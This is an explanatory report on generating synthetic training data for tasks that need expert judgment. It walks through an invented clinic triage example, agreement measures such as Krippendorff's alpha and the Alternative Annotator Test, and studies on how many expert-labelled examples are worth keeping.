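# Training AI models on model-generated data for tasks that require expert judgment

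## What expert judgment tasks are and how model-generated training data is made

A large language model gets its general ability from training on a large amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further on examples of the work they want it to do. A growing share of these examples is synthetic data, meaning that a model wrote all or part of them. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for generating data: real data is running short and costs money to acquire, and developers can request exactly the rare or awkward cases that real collections lack.

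An expert judgment task is one whose answers trained people assess without an answer key or a mechanical check, and on which those people may reasonably disagree. Examples include deciding whether a legal argument holds and what a person with two conflicting duties should do. Programming exercises are often easier to check, because if a model writes an exercise with a solution, a computer can run the solution and discard it if it fails. Few people are qualified to write examples for expert judgment tasks, and they are expensive to hire, which makes model-written examples tempting. But without an answer key, the bad examples are hard to find.

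The running example is an invented clinic with illustrative numbers. Patients send it 300 messages each working day. Nurses read them and decide which patients need a call the same day, usually about 30. The clinic wants a model to make that decision. It has 20,000 old messages on file, with a record of who got a call but no note of why, and three senior nurses who can together spare ten hours a week for the project. If a nurse takes three minutes to read a message, decide and write down a reason, the three can produce 200 examples a week and would need 100 weeks to get through the whole file.

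One of the messages comes from a 58-year-old man who started new blood-pressure tablets on Monday. He feels dizzy when he stands up and asks whether he should stop taking them. One nurse would ring him at once because he could fall. Another would send written advice and ring tomorrow. Waiting to see what happens would not show which nurse was right, because if he comes to no harm, the second nurse may have judged well or been lucky.

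### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Anyone can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing a conclusion about what a research paper implies, lack clear evaluation criteria.

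"Fuzzy" covers three situations that call for different training data.

Sometimes experts agree on an answer but cannot state the rule behind it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether an image contains a bus, which people do reliably even though nobody can write down precisely what makes the answer right. A clinical example might be a mother's note that her baby is "not himself today". Every nurse would call her, but each would give a different account of what in the note decided it. The nurses' decisions are more useful here than any rule they could write, so a developer who collects only their rules loses most of what they know.

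Competent nurses disagree about whether to call the dizzy man today. A training example that says only "call today" would hide that disagreement. If three in five nurses would call him, the accurate record is that split, so the decision in the example can be a distribution over answers instead of a single answer.

Experts can also all make the same mistake. Suppose all the clinic's nurses read polite, understated messages as less urgent than they are. They would agree with each other, and asking more nurses with the same habit wouldn't correct the error. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks like this, where human judgment is systematically flawed.

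All three can come up in one clinic in a single morning, so they describe individual cases better than whole professions. The first and the third look identical to an outsider because the experts agree in both.

### The four parts of a training example

A training example for such a task can have four parts. The case is the situation given to the model, including the facts it must weigh: the man's message, his age and his new tablets. The decision is the answer that the example presents as right. The reasons explain the decision. Feedback is a score or preference that a person or a model gives to answers from the model being trained.

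Three parties can supply these parts: an expert, the designer who plans the dataset, and a model. In the clinic the work could fall out as follows. (A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer; a model judge is a model that does the scoring.)

| Part | Expert | Designer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | picks real messages from the file or writes one from experience | lists the kinds of message to cover | writes new messages to fit the list |
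| Decision | decides each message independently | writes rules for the plain cases | decides, or estimates how nurses would split |
| Reasons | writes down why | lists the facts that a good reason must mention | writes an explanation for a decision |
| Feedback | scores or compares answers | writes the principles or the rubric | scores or compares answers as a model judge |

Models generate some parts of a training example better than others. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write about 52,000 instructions, with inputs and answers. One author checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited their instruction, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. GPT-3 is very old and its percentages should not be applied to current models, but the order is still worth remembering,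 since GPT-3 posed problems much better than it solved them. When asked for material for a task such as spotting grammatical errors, GPT-3 also tended to write sentences without errors, so for tasks of that kind Wang and colleagues chose the label first and asked for a text to match. A clinic that simply asks a model for "patient messages" could likewise get very few that need a call.

Unlike the other parts, feedback cannot be prepared in advance, because it attaches to answers that do not exist until training is under way, and training produces a great many of them. In a legal experiment in *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the model in training wrote eight answers to each of about 2,800 questions, or some 22,400 answers to score in a single pass. At three minutes an answer, the clinic's nurses would need over two years to score them all. This is why models took over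 scoring early, and why people often contribute to feedback by writing a rubric or a set of principles.

Model judgments are also cheaper than human ones. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. These prices are for ordinary preference data; judgments from nurses and lawyers presumably cost more.

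Human and synthetic preference data also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise averages out as the developer collects more judgments, but bias remains, and a model trained on the data can learn it. The rule fits the example of the dizzy man well enough. It fails for the understated messages because the nurses' own judgments are biased, and a model that learned from human writing may well share that bias.

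### How a model learns from the examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. For each case, training adjusts the model to make each token of the example answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) more probable given the text before it. The model learns the decision, the reasons and the tone together, and it learns wrong decisions as readily as right ones.

Preference training uses two answers to the same case and a judgment about which is better. The developer can train a separate reward model on many such pairs to score new answers, then adjust the main model to produce answers that score highly. Other methods adjust the main model on the pairs directly. Lambert stresses that, unlike fine-tuning, preference training teaches the model about the whole answer instead of the next token, and also teaches it what to avoid. This has some appeal for the clinic, because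 a nurse who could not write an ideal reply to the dizzy man may easily tell which of two replies is worse.

The third method is reinforcement learning, in the form called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, and the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, later applied it on a larger scale, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model writes several answers to one case. A judge or a reward model scores each, and the training program computes an "advantage" for every answer:

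advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the model more likely to give answers like those with a positive advantage and less likely to give answers like those with a negative one. Suppose the clinic's model writes four replies to the dizzy man and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training pushes the model towards the last two replies and away from the first two.

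If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. *RePO* (2025) reports that this usually happens because tasks are too easy or too hard, or because the model's answers have become too similar. It also happens in expert work. Kulikov and colleagues found that on many legal questions written by a model in the ordinary way, four or five of a small model's five attempts scored zero. Such a question may be excellent as a legal question but nearly useless for training that model.

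The formula reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, so the least bad of four bad replies is still reinforced. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four replies score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last receives an advantage of about 1.7, more than the reply that scored 0.8 received in the group above. Lambert describes this bias towards cases where scores vary little, and a proposed variant that drops the division. Small differences are meaningful when a computer marks answers right or wrong, but when a model judge scores a task without clear right answers, a difference of 0.02 may be an accident of wording.

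The training methods need different parts of an example. Fine-tuning needs a decision, and also reasons if the model is to give them. Preference training and GRPO can work without either, provided that somebody or something can judge the answers. A developer with good cases and a trustworthy judge could therefore train a model without writing down a right answer, though for expert judgment tasks the result depends almost entirely on how trustworthy the judge is.

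### From Self-Instruct to agents that build datasets

Two papers from December 2022 set the pattern. Wang and colleagues started *Self-Instruct* from 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model, asked for more, and kept a new one only if its wording did not overlap too much with those already in the pool. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the result raised its score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Many of the generated answers were wrong but did little damage, which is understandable because GPT-3 was mostly learning to follow an instruction at all, and a wrong answer can still have the right form. GPT-3 was both the teacher (the model that generates the data) and the student (the model that learns from it). Alpaca's developers soon separated the roles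 by taking the answers from another OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes. In the second paper, *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), the model also wrote the feedback. A model at Anthropic answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers using a written principle, revised them, and was fine-tuned on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices trained the model that supplied the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human labels of harm. People still wrote the principles, of which there were only about ten, chosen in what the paper calls a "fairly ad hoc" way. Crowdworkers had also written many of the provoking prompts, and every label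 for helpfulness came from a person.

*Self-Instruct* filtered examples by length and wording, which could not show whether an example would teach a model anything. By 2026 developers were using agents to judge this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and adapt what they do next. In Meta's *Autodata*, an agent has one model write a case, has a weaker and a stronger model attempt it, and has the case rewritten if their scores are unsuitable. *J-Zero* (2026) goes further by starting with no data. One model generates tasks, another attempts them and a third judges the attempts, and the system keeps the tasks on which scores vary. These systems directly address the problem of equal scores. They do less to ensure that the scores are reliable, and Zhang and colleagues warn that using a model to score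 or filter data introduces that model's biases. In Kulikov and colleagues' legal experiments, a single model, Kimi-K2.6, directed the work, wrote the questions and rubrics, and judged the answers during training. For the final test they added a second grader, GPT-5, which is also a model, and it ranked the training methods in the same order.

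## Measuring how far experts agree and whether a model can label in their place

Before the clinic generates any data, it should find out how often its nurses agree. Their agreement limits what a model can learn from them. It also limits how well anyone can check the model's labels, since a label that differs from one nurse's may match another's.

Measuring agreement takes little work. In this example, three nurses label the same ten messages without seeing each other's answers. Ten messages are enough to show the arithmetic. The last column lists a model's answers, for use later.

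| Message | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chest pain since last night | call | call | call | call |
| 2. Baby "not himself today" | call | call | call | wait |
| 3. Dizzy on new tablets | call | call | wait | call |
| 4. Rash after an antibiotic | call | wait | wait | wait |
| 5. Back pain, "probably nothing" | wait | wait | call | wait |
| 6–10. Five routine requests | wait | wait | wait | wait |

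### Two ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of nurses who side with the majority. All three nurses agree on seven of the ten messages, so the share for each of those is 1. It is two thirds for the messages about the dizzy man, the rash and the back pain. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) ÷ 10 = 0.9.

The share of nurses who give the majority answer overstates how much they agree. With three nurses and two possible answers, at least two must always agree, so the share can never fall below two thirds. It would average 0.75 even if the nurses chose their answers by tossing coins.

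Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same message that differ. Three nurses make three pairs per message, or 30 pairs in total. The three split messages each contribute two differing pairs, so the observed disagreement is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole table differ. The nurses gave 10 "call" labels and 20 "wait" labels, so that chance is 2 × 10 × 20 ÷ (30 × 29), or about 0.46. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.57.

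An alpha of 1 means the nurses never disagree. An alpha of 0 means two labels on the same message match no more often than two labels picked at random from the whole table, and a negative alpha means they match less often. If the nurses rated urgency from 1 to 5 instead, a variant of the formula would count a gap of one point as a smaller disagreement than a gap of four.

Alpha also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the clinic had drawn its ten messages at random and got routine requests instead of the messages about chest pain and the baby. The nurses would still split on three messages and the majority share would still be 0.9, but only 4 of the 30 labels would be "call". Alpha would drop to 0.16 even though the nurses were no worse than before. Since only one in ten of the clinic's messages needs a call, the clinic should add urgent and borderline messages to the sample and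 report alpha and the majority share along with the mix of messages.

The two measures can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same labels. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports both for ten tasks in which crowd workers labelled texts. For the topic of a news article, the average majority share was 0.80 and alpha was 0.51. For whether a text was humorous, the share was 0.68 and alpha was only 0.06. About seven people labelled each of the texts in the humour task, and seven people choosing between two labels at random would average a share of 0.66.

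Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. The three nurses' agreement does not meet that standard.

### How far experts agree in practice

Experts often fail it too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected existing datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. In one, experts rated the emotional support that chatbots and people gave to queer teenagers, and pairs of experts chose the same label 69% of the time. In another, experts judged which of two chatbot conversations was better, and pairs agreed 66% of the time. Corrected for chance using Fleiss's kappa, which is closely related to alpha, the figures were 0.53 and 0.49.

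The clinic can't tell from a low agreement figure alone why the nurses disagree. One nurse may be more cautious than the rest, the messages may leave out something the nurses need to know, or there may be no single correct medical answer. The clinic would respond differently in each case.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tries to separate such causes. HealthBench is OpenAI's medical evaluation dataset, in which physicians mark whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, so differences in how strict doctors are explain little of it. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, and neither medical specialty nor the dataset's own labels reduced it.

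The physicians had also noted when a case was uncertain and why. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that they would disagree, but genuine medical ambiguity had no effect.

 

This result has two limitations for the clinic. First, missing context explained only about 3% of the total variance, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained and includes both real differences of opinion and mistakes. Second, the physicians were grading answers against a criterion, not deciding what to do for a patient. They may agree that an answer handled an ambiguous case sensibly but disagree about the case itself.

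Replacing a nurse or training the three of them on how strict to be would probably change little. Adding facts missing from a message, such as what other medicines the dizzy man takes, might help somewhat. Several nurses still have to read the same messages, because the clinic can't save time by predicting which ones they will disagree on. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, predictions from surface features of the cases scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

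### The Alternative Annotator Test

Once the clinic knows how far its nurses agree, it can ask whether a model could label messages in their place. It could measure the model's accuracy against the majority label, but it isn't obvious how high that accuracy should be. Calderon and colleagues instead compare the model with each nurse. They argue that the model can do a nurse's labeling if its labels match the rest of the group's at least as closely as a nurse's do.

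The test first leaves out nurse A. The model's score on each message is the share of the remaining nurses who gave the same label as it did, and nurse A is scored in the same way. On the message about the rash, B and C both chose "wait", so the model scores 1 and nurse A scores 0. On the message about the baby, the model scores 0 and nurse A scores 1. They tie on the other eight messages.

Next comes a count of how often each was at least as close to the group as the other, with ties counting for both. The model was at least as close on nine messages out of ten, and so was nurse A. Repeating this for the other nurses gives:

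| Nurse left out | Model at least as close | Nurse at least as close | Bar for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The bar in the last column is the nurse's figure minus a cost allowance, because a model is much cheaper than a nurse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

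The model succeeds against a nurse if it exceeds the threshold for that nurse by more than chance would explain. A paired t-test on the message-by-message results checks this for each nurse, with a correction for running several tests at once. The winning rate is the share of nurses against whom the model succeeds, and the model passes if that rate is 0.5 or higher.

Ten messages are too few for this. The t-test requires at least 30, and for smaller samples Calderon and colleagues prescribe the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and strongly recommend collecting more labels. They advise using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. If the clinic's three nurses each labeled 100 messages at three minutes per message, the work would take 15 hours in total, or a week and a half of the time they can spare.

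If the model passes, the clinic may use its labels only where it would otherwise have recruited another nurse of the same standard for the same kind of message. A pass doesn't show that the labels are right. If the pattern in the table held over 100 messages, the model would beat all three nurses while missing 10 of the 30 patients whom most nurses would ring. The test counts a missed call and a needless call as equally bad. It also can't detect a mistake that the nurses share. If they all underestimate the urgency of understated messages, a model that does the same would score very well.

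Rare labels weaken the test further. If 10 of 100 random messages need a call and the nurses agree on all 100, a model that labels every message as not needing a call ties with each nurse on 90 of them. It scores 0.9 and passes, since the bar is 0.8. Calderon and colleagues saw this happen on one aspect of a summarisation dataset, where human annotators gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed because it was the only model that gave top scores as often. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the rarity of its majority label. With those weights, the model in the nurse example scores 0.5 and fails.

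The quality of the annotators can also push the result either way. When annotators disagree a lot, it is hard to tell who is closer to the group, and the model usually fails. But in simulations with very noisy annotators, a more consistent model could pass even with no cost allowance, because the human labels were so poor. When there were also many categories, everyone tended to disagree with everyone else, and the resulting ties helped the model. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report agreement among the annotators with the result and, where it is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and label more items.

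The allowance needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at values above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. The suggested values fall between these, where the choice can determine whether a model passes. The rule of thumb also sets the largest allowance for experts, because their time costs the most, but expert tasks are often where errors do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value, and a clinic should choose one for that reason.

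In their own experiments with six models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompting. The averages hid differences within each task. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that needed more emotional intelligence or context. Putting four labelled examples in the prompt helped almost every model, while asking for step-by-step reasoning often reduced agreement. Today's models are stronger, but averages probably still hide such differences, so the clinic should test medication questions separately from cases involving worried parents.

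All of this assumes that the human labels are worth matching. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, doubt that this is often true. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences, in which a measurement is unreliable if repeating it gives inconsistent results, and invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing. Agreement with human labels is weak evidence of validity when researchers collected those labels with vague instructions. Their example is the same summarisation dataset, whose original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later researchers gave model judges other definitions and scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, but still treated correlation with the human scores as evidence of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work showing that high uncertainty among the human labellers can inflate such correlations.

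### Subjective tasks and synthetic training data

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether low agreement also makes a task harder to teach with synthetic data. For each of ten tasks, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a label and had it write texts to fit, producing 3,000 texts per label. They did this once without showing the model any real texts and once with a few as examples. They then trained small classifiers on either the synthetic texts or the same amount of real data, and tested them on real texts.

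To rank the tasks by objectivity, 54 crowd workers compared them in pairs. These are some of the results for one classifier, BERT. The scores are macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight.

| Task | Alpha among people | Real data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.51 | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam | 0.27 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
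| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.01 | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |

Across the six most subjective tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic texts generated without examples lost 27.4 points on average. Within eight of the ten tasks, the classifier was also more accurate on texts where people agreed about the label. Classifiers trained on real data showed the same tendency, but usually more weakly.

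In the humour row, a classifier trained on real data scored 97% on labels that people could barely agree on. It had probably learned something about how the dataset was put together, which synthetic texts would lack. Part of the 41-point loss may therefore come from losing that shortcut rather than from recognising humour less well. In the irony row, however, synthetic texts with examples beat the real data.

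GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and Li and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over even to GPT-4. Nobody seems to have repeated the ten tasks with a current model, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Li and colleagues attributed the gap partly to GPT-3.5 writing less varied texts than people did, especially on subjective tasks, and better models may well have improved on that. But the official label on a divisive text is usually a majority vote, and a better model would not make that label the only defensible answer.

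In one recent comparison, newer models labelled sentences more accurately than students did, though the students did poorly. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examined evaluative language in TED talks. Annotators decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it conveyed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students did the task after a semester of training, as did three open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. A senior researcher labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard.

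On the three categories, the students' average alpha with each other was between 0.19 and 0.23, while each model's alpha with the senior researcher was between 0.23 and 0.47. So the models agreed with the expert more than the students agreed with each other, but Imamovic and colleagues still concluded that neither the human nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier. When they fine-tuned Qwen on the senior researcher's labels instead, it improved at spotting evaluative sentences but did badly at naming the overlapping categories.

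Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. One annotator read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as a comment on the years, and another read it as a judgment of behaviour. In a long sentence with two evaluations, two annotators labelled different halves. The guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a speaker stated or what the speaker implied. The students were also working in a second language. Because there was only one senior researcher, there is no way to know whether two would have agreed, so it is hard to say how much better a model could have done.

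### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about what to do when annotators label the same item differently. The traditional approach is to keep the majority label and treat the others as errors. The TED talk annotations offer some support for this, because tired students missed obvious evaluations and a clearer guideline would have settled other disagreements. The HealthBench result also supports it, to the extent that physicians disagreed because of missing facts rather than real medical ambiguity.

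The opposing view is that a split can be the most accurate description of a case, and that a majority vote removes it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of offensive language, where a single annotator, frequently from an under-represented group, often spots what the others miss. Outvoting that person makes the label worse. The nurse who would have rung about the back pain may also have spotted something the others missed, if she once saw a similar message turn out to be serious.

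Each side is right about some cases. To find out which, the clinic can have the nurses decide some of the messages again a few weeks later. If nurse C changes her mind about the back pain, her vote was at least partly noise. If all three repeat their answers after someone has filled in the missing facts, they hold different views, and more votes from the same three won't resolve the disagreement. Imamovic and colleagues recommend discussion, which can clear up misread instructions, but it should come after the independent decisions because a junior nurse may just defer to the others.

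A model that labels in place of people can miss minority judgments. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) used four datasets on sentiment, social norms and offensive language that recorded every annotator's label. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to answer as different crowd workers, and varied the sampling settings to encourage different answers. GPT-3.5 matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often. For example, one of three people flagged a remark suggesting that talk of Russian sources called for talk of "Jewish sources" too, but GPT-3.5 did not flag it under any of the five settings.

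Some of this follows automatically, since a model that gives the majority label on an item cannot also give the minority one. Better evidence is that GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the same label where people disagreed, even though Das and colleagues had asked it to answer as different people. On one dataset it often marked as offensive what people had marked as harmless, so its consistency came partly from its own labelling tendencies and not only from following the human majority. When Das and colleagues then trained a classifier on the model labels, the lean towards majority opinions grew stronger and some minority opinions disappeared entirely.

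These models are old, and newer ones may be able to represent a wider range of opinion, but the usual way of choosing a labeller would still penalise them for doing so. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the test scores labels by accuracy, as in the clinic example, the best possible model always predicts the majority vote. A model that chose "call" for the dizzy man two times in three, as the nurses did, would score worse than one that chose it every time. For subjective tasks, they propose giving more weight to items where one annotator raises an alarm, or to annotators whose perspective matters most, but the test doesn't specify those weights, so somebody has to choose them.

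The clinic should store each nurse's label separately, with any reason she gave, whether or not it later trains a model on the nurses' disagreements. If it keeps only the majority label, nobody can tell afterwards which messages labeled "wait" had worried one nurse in three.

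## Deciding how much expert-made data to keep

The clinic's nurses can label about 200 messages a week, and a model can label that many in minutes, so the clinic must decide how many of the nurses' examples are worth paying for. Several research groups have studied this question by replacing human-made examples with synthetic ones and measuring how the trained model changed.

### Replacing human examples a share at a time

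Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human-made training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets. In four, a model must judge whether a passage supports a claim, and in the other four it must answer a question about a passage. For every human-made example, they had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic one from the same passage, after showing it three human examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on training sets of constant size in which the synthetic share rose from zero to 100%. The test examples were always human-made.

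On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with model-generated ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% often reduced it more than replacing the first 90% had. With training sets of 5,000 examples, models trained on just 125 human examples and the rest model-generated reliably outperformed models trained on no human examples. The pattern held whether GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the examples, and across trained models of very different sizes. With training sets of 1,000, the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the pattern disappeared.

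Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples it would take to match 200 extra human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of increasing size and fitted a curve:

score = a + b × log(number of synthetic examples)

The researchers then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new score. Using the curve of score against synthetic set size, they found how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to reach that score. They repeated this with synthetic sets of several starting sizes.

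| Dataset | Task | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | check claims against Wikipedia | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 |
| ROPES | apply a passage to a new situation | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 |
| WANLI | judge whether one statement follows from another | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 |
| FairyTaleQA | answer questions about children's stories | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 |

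The estimates vary so much partly because the curve is logarithmic. Once it flattens, a small gain in score takes a very large number of synthetic examples. On FEVER the scores had already levelled off, so more data of either kind barely helped. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest numbers literally and suggest that human data may sometimes add something that no amount of synthetic data can supply.

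The 125 human examples may have mattered so much because they taught the model the conventions of the dataset it was tested on. In another experiment, which tested the model on a dataset it hadn't seen in training, its score fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, with no sudden drop at the end. Human data still helped, but a small amount had an outsized effect only when it came from the same dataset as the test. The human examples did differ in style from GPT-3.5's, which had longer questions and copied more of the passage's wording.

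That is good news for the clinic, because its nurses would label the same kind of messages the model will later receive. It also means 125 examples might teach a model how the nurses write and what thresholds they usually apply, but not much about unusual patients.

The 90% figure probably doesn't carry over to most expert judgment, which is less clear-cut than fact verification and question answering. In those tasks, the answer is in the passage and two careful readers will usually agree on it. Li and colleagues found that synthetic data did worst on subjective tasks, so the clinic should expect to replace a smaller share. Ashok and May also told GPT-3.5 which label each claim should have. Without that instruction, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets.

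A smaller experiment comes closer to expert judgment. Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation*, trained a classifier to grade student tutors' replies to a pupil who had recently moved from Mexico. A good reply showed interest in the pupil's background. The team started with 51 human-graded replies and added replies from GPT-4o in batches of 25. The classifier did best with 200 synthetic replies, or 80% of the total, with its score rising from 0.744 to 0.774 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The team says the gain was probably not statistically significant. It was also the best of about 40 measurements on the same test replies, and the best of that many will usually look good by chance alone.

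Borchers and colleagues kept every human example and added synthetic ones, whereas Ashok and May removed human examples, so their percentages measure different things. In pre-training, where a model first learns from huge amounts of text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the best mixture contained only about 30% rephrased synthetic text. The clinic would do better to ask how many expert examples it needs than what percentage of its data they should make up.

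### Radiology reports

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tested synthetic data on medical text. Their models read sentences from chest X-ray reports and mark the phrases that name a body part or a finding, with separate models for present, absent and uncertain findings. They trained each model on expert-labelled sentences, on the same number of synthetic ones, or on all the expert-labelled sentences plus about 30% more that were synthetic. The scores are F1, which falls when a model marks wrong phrases or misses right ones.

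| Category | Example | Expert only | Synthetic only | Expert plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | "lungs" | 93.2 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Finding present | "effusion" | 85.2 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Finding absent | "no consolidation" | 95.4 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Finding uncertain | "possible edema" | 75.6 | 75.6 | 77.8 |

Synthetic-only training came within about two points in every category. The gap was largest for body parts, the clearest category, and there was no gap for uncertain findings. These results don't support Shetty and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic-only training does best in the clearer categories and lags slightly in more variable ones. But there were only 41 test sentences for uncertain findings, so a few phrases could move that score by several points.

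The "synthetic only" data also depended on expert work. Experts first had to label a few hundred reports. The model that wrote the sentences saw two or three similar expert-labelled reports each time, and a second model corrected its labels using three more as reference.

The synthetic sentences helped most where expert labels were scarce. With 50 expert-labelled examples of uncertain findings, adding 50 synthetic ones raised F1 from 61 to 71, averaged over five runs, and adding more brought no further gain. When the models already had the full expert set, extra synthetic sentences made three of the four models worse. Shetty and colleagues suspect that missing labels were the cause. A rough automatic check suggested that 23% to 53% of the phrases that should have had a label lacked one, depending on the category, although the check probably overcounts.

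The task is also easier than it sounds because a radiologist has already examined the X-ray. The model only has to recognise that the radiologist's phrase "possible edema" expresses doubt, whereas the clinic's model has to make the decision itself.

### German law and the value of a source text

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated legal training data from the text of German statutes, without any expert-written examples. In the simple version, GPT-4 read a section of a statute and wrote a few questions and answers about it. The more elaborate version covered four levels of difficulty: questions about the wording, questions in a client's language, short scenarios, and problems that need several sections at once. A reviewing model then compared each answer with the statute and removed unsupported or repetitive examples, which left 23,905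 of 31,777.

Under one section of the civil code, possession passes to the heir. The simple method produced a question that tests whether a model can find this rule, asking which section governs the inheritance of possession. The elaborate method produced a case that tests whether a model can apply it. In the case, a tenant dies and an acquaintance removes valuables from the flat before the heir can get there, wrongly arguing that the heir doesn't possess them yet.

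The simple data helped little and did some harm. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on open questions about legal documents from the web from 43.0% to 35.4%, while the elaborate data raised it to 55.4%. On open questions about the civil code, Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 36.8% to 46.6% with the simple data and to 76.4% with the elaborate data. Since the elaborate version changed both the questions and the filtering, the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

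Part of that 40-point gain on open answers may come from Gemma learning to answer in the form that the judge model, GPT-4.1, scored highly. On multiple-choice questions about the same code, Gemma gained only 8 points. Bashir and colleagues call their method a robust alternative to manual annotation, but they never trained a model on human-made examples for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much lawyers' answers would have added.

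Still, the statutes helped in ways that a bare request for "legal questions" wouldn't have. The generating model was given the relevant section, so it didn't have to rely on recall, and the reviewer could check its output against the same text. Since each section covers a different matter, working through the code also produced varied questions. Ashok and May also generated their synthetic examples from real passages, which they suggest made purely synthetic training less risky.

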